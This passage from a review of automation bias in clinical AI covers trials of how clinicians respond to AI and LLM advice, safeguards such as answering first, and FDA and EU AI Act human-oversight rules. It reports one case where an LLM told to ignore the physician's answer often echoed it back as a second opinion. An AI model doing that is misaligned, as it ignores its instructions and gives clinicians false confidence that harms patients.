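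Xu and colleagues also classified people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. They report that deferential participants had been less accurate to begin with, but this follows partly from the definition. For example, a physician who ignored the AI and got 11.5% of images right would have a 78% chance of being wrong on both of two images that the AI got wrong, and so would usually count as deferential. The comparison with 320 medical students, who were more often deferential after adjustment for skin expertise, has the same problem.

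Written explanations may also have made physicians reject some correct advice. With explanations, physicians' accuracy rose by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. Accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, so nearly all of this difference must come from cases where it was right, though the difference was not significant and may be due to chance. Physicians who read the explanations were better at knowing when they were right, with a correlation of 0.49 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.08 without AI.

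### Formats for an LLM's reasoning

Radiologists have more knowledge to draw on when checking an explanation of a scan. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reported an experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases. One group worked without an LLM. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a plain diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

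Step-by-step arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working without an LLM (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The plain diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither increase was significant. The researchers also counted how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's, using the top diagnosis when GPT-4 gave a list.

| Format of GPT-4's answer | Matched it when diagnosis and explanation were right | Matched it when both were wrong |
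|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted wrong advice just as rarely as those who saw only a plain diagnosis, so the table gives no evidence that the reasoning itself helped them catch errors. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians find and correct an LLM's errors, which may be true compared with the list. Part of the step-by-step format's advantage over the plain diagnosis comes from GPT-4, which was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step and 75% when asked for a plain diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the step-by-step format, but the format had no significant advantage in cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

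The list's 80% is less alarming than it looks because the cases GPT-4 got wrong differed between formats. Its top diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the list, five with the plain diagnosis and four with the step-by-step argument. The errors in the list may have been more plausible than the others. The radiologists also did not give a diagnosis before they saw GPT-4's, so some matches on wrong answers were probably mistakes they would have made anyway.

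The list may still mislead doctors, even though they normally consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. The correct diagnosis was missing from GPT-4's list in four of the 20 cases.

Explanations therefore seem most useful when they point to something the reader can check and knows how to interpret. If the explanation is "At home for ten days", the psychiatrist can ask the patient why, and the reason may be a sprained ankle. "Behaviour consistent with early relapse" sounds more clinical but only restates the flag. Even a sound, checkable explanation may not describe how the software reached its answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which LLMs' explanations did not reflect the basis for their decisions.

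### Whether the clinician or the AI should go first

Clinicians who commit to an answer before they see the software's can compare the two. In a 2021 study whose participants were not clinicians, Buçinca and colleagues found that measures of this kind, which they called cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although participants liked them less.

A more recent trial of the order of work started from the opposite problem, too little trust in the AI. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored hardly any better than those without it, and much worse than GPT-4 alone. All the physicians with access whose transcripts survived had used GPT-4, so their scores were not due to leaving it unused.

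This is evidence of under-reliance, but the physicians may not have seen the answers that GPT-4 gave when it worked alone. The researchers had carefully refined their instructions to GPT-4 for that comparison, while the physicians wrote their own, and only 8 of the 50 physicians in the trial used LLMs every week. Some physicians may have written poor prompts, received poor answers, and had good reason to ignore them. GPT-4's score when working alone also came from only three attempts at the vignettes.

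Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to solve both problems with a customised version of GPT-4. The system analysed each case in a fixed format, then produced a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. The researchers randomised 70 physicians either to see the AI's analysis before giving their own or to answer first and then revise. The vignettes and scoring were the same as in the 2024 trial.

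Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they answered first. This 3-point difference was not significant, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The physicians who answered first had averaged 75% before they saw the AI's analysis. GPT-4 alone scored nearly 90%.

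The improvement over the 2024 trial suggests that a better-designed system can reduce under-reliance, though the later physicians also had more experience with LLMs. It is much weaker evidence about over-trust, because Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and with an AI this accurate, almost anything that made physicians follow it more would have raised their scores. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Some of those changes might have happened if the physicians had just looked at the case again.

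Xu and colleagues also varied the order, and their AI made mistakes. They report that both physicians and the public did worse on the cases the AI got wrong when its answer came first. Overall accuracy after a second look was about the same in either order. The share of physicians classed as deferential rose most, by 19 percentage points, with written explanations. But dividing 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation leaves about 19 in each, so that difference amounts to about four people.

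Together, the two studies suggest that advice is more persuasive when it comes first, which helps when it is right and does harm when it is wrong, so the better order depends on the tool. A physician whose AI usually outperforms her may gain from seeing its analysis early. But the psychiatrist should form a view of her patient before looking at a relapse alarm that is wrong five times out of six.

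Answering first has a drawback if the clinician then gives her answer to an LLM, because the LLM may repeat it. In a sample of 58 cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The AI had instructions to ignore the physician's answer, but it seems to have often repeated that answer anyway. A physician who sees her own opinion presented as a second opinion may become more confident without any new evidence. Software could avoid this by completing its analysis before it receives the clinician's answer, and showing the analysis only after she has answered.

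Physicians who answered first also took longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 when the AI went first, but the difference was not significant. The difference grew to about a minute and a half after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure, some of whom had pasted in the vignette without their own answers. In a busy clinic, more people would probably skip the first answer or type something just to get past the screen.

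### The effort of correcting an error

Clinicians may accept wrong advice because rejecting it takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Some participants, chosen at random, had to type the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. The others only had to mark it.

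The extra work of typing a correction made participants less willing to mark figures as wrong. They missed more real errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for those who did not have to type a correction, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

If the same is true of clinicians, a system that requires a written reason for overriding an alert, but not for accepting it, will lead them to accept more alerts, both wrong and correct. Whether that helps patients depends on how often the alerts are right. To avoid pushing clinicians toward either response, a hospital could require the same effort for both, though Beck and colleagues did not test this.

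More effort would not have caught every error. Participants corrected 82% of figures with a simple copying mistake but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which emissions to count. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. Similarly, a clinician who does not know that a flat phone battery can show up as inactivity will have difficulty catching that error, however carefully she reads the dashboard.

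People who were sceptical of AI did better than people who liked it, mainly because they missed fewer errors. But the AI was wrong about four of the seven figures that counted towards the results, so anyone who rejected every figure would have been right 57% of the time. With a tool that was usually right, the same scepticism might have lowered their accuracy, so the result does not give hospitals a reason to choose sceptics to check their software.

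### Training

Training could teach clinicians what the software gets wrong, so that they reject correct advice less often than they would after a general warning. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise for 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for one case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94.

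Students whose accuracy changed, whether it rose or fell, rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. This differs slightly from the experiment by Ryan and colleagues, in which many physicians did not recognise or admit the influence. The students ranked the diagnoses twice within one exercise, which may have made the change easier to notice.

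The exercise does not show whether the lecture helped, because Hayden and colleagues compared the students with their own earlier answers and not with students who had missed the lecture. The students with the lowest initial scores gained the most, but people who score very low tend to do better on a second attempt anyway. Some of the 26 might also have changed a correct answer even without the chatbot.

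In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors lowered the scores of physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course. In the 2026 trial of traffic-light cues, the cues raised the scores of physicians who were also all trained. Other safeguards can therefore help trained physicians, but neither trial measured how much training itself helps, because neither included an untrained group.

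### Benefits and costs of each safeguard

| Safeguard | Evidence | Benefit | Cost or unanswered question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy and a traffic light | Qazi and colleagues: 72 trained physicians | Scores 7.6 points higher overall | Effect on correct advice unclear; the light can also be wrong |
| Hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong | Jabbour and colleagues: 259 hospital clinicians | Less unnecessary treatment than with wrong predictions on screen | 42% of needed treatments missed, compared with 31% without AI; some correct advice lost |
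| Written explanations | Xu and colleagues: 623 members of the public and 153 physicians | Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better | Wrong explanations misled the public more; physicians may have rejected more correct advice |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Spitzer and colleagues: 101 radiologists | Accuracy 12.2 points higher than without an LLM; no sign that radiologists rejected more correct advice | Radiologists accepted wrong advice as often as with a plain diagnosis |
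| Clinician answers before seeing the AI's analysis | Everett and colleagues: 70 physicians; Xu and colleagues | Some evidence of less deference to wrong advice | Less benefit from correct advice; more time; an LLM may echo the clinician |
| Same effort to accept or reject advice | Beck and colleagues: 2,784 online workers, indirect evidence | Might prevent people from accepting errors to save work | Not tested directly; people may also reject more correct advice |
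| Lecture and practice with a chatbot | Hayden and colleagues: 185 medical students | 65 students improved after using the chatbot | 26 got worse; no untrained group for comparison |

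## What regulators and hospitals require

American and European law both rely on clinicians to catch errors made by the software they use. In the United States, software that lets clinicians check its recommendations can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. In the European Union, makers of high-risk AI systems will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

### The American test of independent review

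In December 2016 Congress removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets that law. This guidance, which binds nobody, dates from 29 January 2026 and corrects a version issued three weeks earlier, which had replaced one from 2022. Software falls outside device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

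- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors.
- It uses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

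The FDA recommends that makers meet the independent-review criterion by naming the intended users and patients, listing the data the software needs, and describing in plain language how they developed and tested it. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected data. That could help the psychiatrist most, because a message such as "no location data on four of ten days" would give her a reason to doubt the amber flag.

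In the FDA webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) present the agency's view that automation bias can cause errors of both commission and omission. The FDA says the bias increases in urgent situations, when users have too little time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the independent-review criterion.

The time-pressure experiments described earlier support this rule only weakly. The rule still makes sense, because even an unbiased clinician needs time to review a recommendation.

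Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the guidance, includes the agency's examples of what is and isn't regulated as a device. Drug-interaction warnings, ranked lists of treatments and summaries of patient data, possibly including some by LLMs, can fall outside device regulation. Software that reads electrocardiograms or sounds an alarm for sepsis remains a device. So does software that ranks depression treatments using clinical studies, if it does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

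The maker of the depression software could presumably avoid device regulation by adding those reports. A psychiatrist with a fifteen-minute appointment would have no time to read them, but the criterion requires only that the software be intended to make review possible. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test usability. A usability test that included wrong recommendations could show whether clinicians catch them.

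The FDA expects software makers to explain the basis of a recommendation even when the software is proprietary. Wang and colleagues describe the workings of NarxCare's overdose score as secret, so the score would seem to fail this criterion.

Lawyers disagree about how much the 2026 revision changed. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* treats it as deregulation, partly because the FDA no longer considers automation bias and urgency when deciding whether software merely supports a clinician. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sees no fundamental shift. Covington has the better case on urgency, because the FDA still considers it under the independent-review criterion, and software has to meet every criterion.

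The more important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. The FDA still classes it as a device, but does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review points out that the agency has not said how it will decide whether only one option is appropriate. The policy covers some scores that predict cardiovascular events, but not a score that predicts them within the next 24 hours. A 30-day suicide risk score, like the one tested at Vanderbilt, falls between the FDA's examples.

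### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires makers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias is a low standard. In experiments by Skitka and by Lyell and colleagues, students knew which source to trust over the software but still followed its wrong advice. A manufacturer might satisfy an inspector with a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, but nothing in these experiments suggests that this would change what clinicians do.

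Much therefore depends on how authorities check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes possible methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a system has an override button, but it would take a study to show whether clinicians press it when the system is wrong.

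The EU AI Act calls hospitals that use high-risk AI "deployers". They must follow the maker's instructions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that they must assign oversight to competent people and support them, monitor the system, and suspend its use if a risk appears. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes responsibility for automation bias as asymmetrically divided between makers and deployers. The maker must enable awareness of the bias, and it controls the screen but not the length of the appointment or the number of patients on the list.

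None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. AI-enabled medical devices are in the second group, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. Makers will then have to comply with both the AI Act and the EU's existing device regulations, because negotiators did not agree on separate treatment for medical technology, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026).

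### Phones, watches and social media posts

The psychiatrist's relapse flag would probably be a device under the FDA's guidance. It resembles the agency's example of software that uses daily readings from a wearable to predict hospitalisation for heart failure, which the agency still considers a device. But the software in another example falls outside device regulation. It tracks the average daily steps of a patient with lung disease, lists follow-up options such as an office visit or a scan, and shows how many days of data are missing.

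A maker could therefore try to avoid device regulation by replacing "raised risk of relapse" with "at home for ten days" and a list of options, such as a phone call and an earlier appointment. That display would be easier to check, but a psychiatrist could still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Many consumer products are not regulated as medical devices, because the FDA does not treat an activity monitor as a device unless its maker intends or markets it for a medical purpose. According to AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, the agency revised its guidance on low-risk wellness products in 2026 to clarify when wearables that measure the body can stay in that category. Massaro and Ernst mention optical sensors that estimate blood pressure and blood oxygen. A patient can therefore bring her psychiatrist a sleep estimate that no regulator has reviewed for clinical use, and it may look as authoritative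 as one from a regulated device.

The boundary between medical devices and wellness products is especially unclear in mental health. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations* reports that experts at a meeting of FDA advisers asked for a clearer distinction between the two.

None of the examples in the FDA's guidance involves social media posts. Software that classified posts for a clinician would fall outside device regulation only if it used information whose relevance to care is supported by "well-understood and accepted sources". That would be hard to show for a depression classifier that works poorly for Black users, so such a classifier would probably be a device if its maker sold it for diagnosis. A consumer app such as Bark presumably would not be, even if a clinician later read its output.

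Whether the AI Act's high-risk rules for medical products apply depends on the product, not the source of its data. Using online posts instead of blood tests would not exempt a mood classifier sold as a medical device. But those rules would not cover a consumer app that is not a medical device, however a clinician used it.

### What hospitals monitor

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on AI. They advise hospitals to monitor the quality of AI tools in use, assess their risks and biases, report safety events confidentially, and train staff. A hospital could do all of this without learning whether its clinicians over-trust a tool.

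Override rates are particularly easy to misread. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 recommendations in each of two hospitals, and 100 are wrong in each. Clinicians in the first hospital override those 100. Clinicians in the second also override 100, but only 10 of those are wrong, so they accept 90 wrong recommendations and reject 90 correct ones. Both hospitals would report an override rate of 10%.

Reviewers could tell the hospitals apart by checking a random sample of accepted recommendations. In a sample of 200, they would find about 20 wrong ones in the second hospital and none in the first. They would still not know how many of these errors the clinicians would have made without the tool.

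| Measure | What it records | Whether it could detect over-trust |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation | How often the tool is right about the hospital's own patients | Not alone, but it shows how much reliance the tool deserves |
| Override rate | How often clinicians reject advice | No, it records only agreement |
| Incident reports | Errors that somebody noticed and reported | In single cases, but not how often it happens |
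| Review of accepted advice | How often clinicians accepted wrong advice | Partly, since they might have made the same errors unaided |
| Clinician's judgement before and after advice | Whether the advice changed her mind | Yes, if reviewers also establish the right answer and what she could have known |
| Simulated cases with known errors | How often clinicians follow wrong advice that they could have caught | Yes, if other clinicians judge the same cases without advice |

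A hospital could run periodic checks with known errors without involving real patients by mixing simulated cases into staff training, some with correct advice and some with wrong. If 20 clinicians each judged five cases with wrong advice and followed that advice in 30 of the 100 cases, the department's true rate would probably be between 20% and 40%. Five cases are too few to assess one person, since someone who follows wrong advice 30% of the time would have a 17% chance of following none of it in five cases. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance requires such checks.

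The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about generative AI before it reaches the market in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The options include repeating benchmark tests and having independent clinicians review samples of the software's inputs and outputs. Those clinicians could find an incorrect summary, but the samples wouldn't show them whether the psychiatrist who received it had believed it.

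The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists automation bias among the things to examine in benchmark tests of how a device communicates. Such tests might catch wording that sounds too certain, but they take place outside clinics and give little evidence of how a busy clinician would respond. The paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. It is open for comment until 19 October 2026.

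Hospitals also build their own models. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. A hospital that controls its own software could record what clinicians thought before they saw a score, but this is harder to arrange with a vendor's product.

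### Whether a human reviewer makes a system safe

Regulators have reasons to rely on human review. American law rests on the assumption that a clinician who can examine the basis of a recommendation will use her own judgement, much as she would with a textbook. In EU law, human oversight is one of several safeguards, intended particularly for risks that remain after makers have met the other requirements. A clinician can also find out things the software cannot, such as why a patient stayed home for ten days.

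But review is not free of errors, and a reviewer can make a good tool worse. If all errors are equally harmful, and a clinician who catches one then makes the right decision, her review reduces errors only when

share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice she catches > share of advice that is correct × share of correct advice she rejects

If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and the clinician catches half of its errors, her review reduces the total number of errors only if she rejects less than about 5.6% of its correct advice. If the tool is wrong in 2% of cases, the limit falls to about 1%. A more accurate tool therefore leaves less room for mistaken overrides, although catching one very dangerous error may justify many needless overrides.

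The limit would have been about 5% for the Swedish family doctors who checked computer-read electrocardiograms. Nobody can tell whether their review made the system safer overall without a count of the correct labels they rejected.

The people who oversee AI may also encourage too much confidence in oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a speaker named Walter who warns that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". This is a particular risk with the FDA's approach because the agency does not conduct a device review of software that passes the independent-review test, so the clinician becomes a more important check on its errors.

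Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. It does not require a second reviewer for medical advice. A second reviewer might help, as one did when the Swedish doctors consulted a cardiologist, but they did so in only nine cases and may already have had doubts. A second opinion would also be less useful if both clinicians had seen the software's answer before forming their own.
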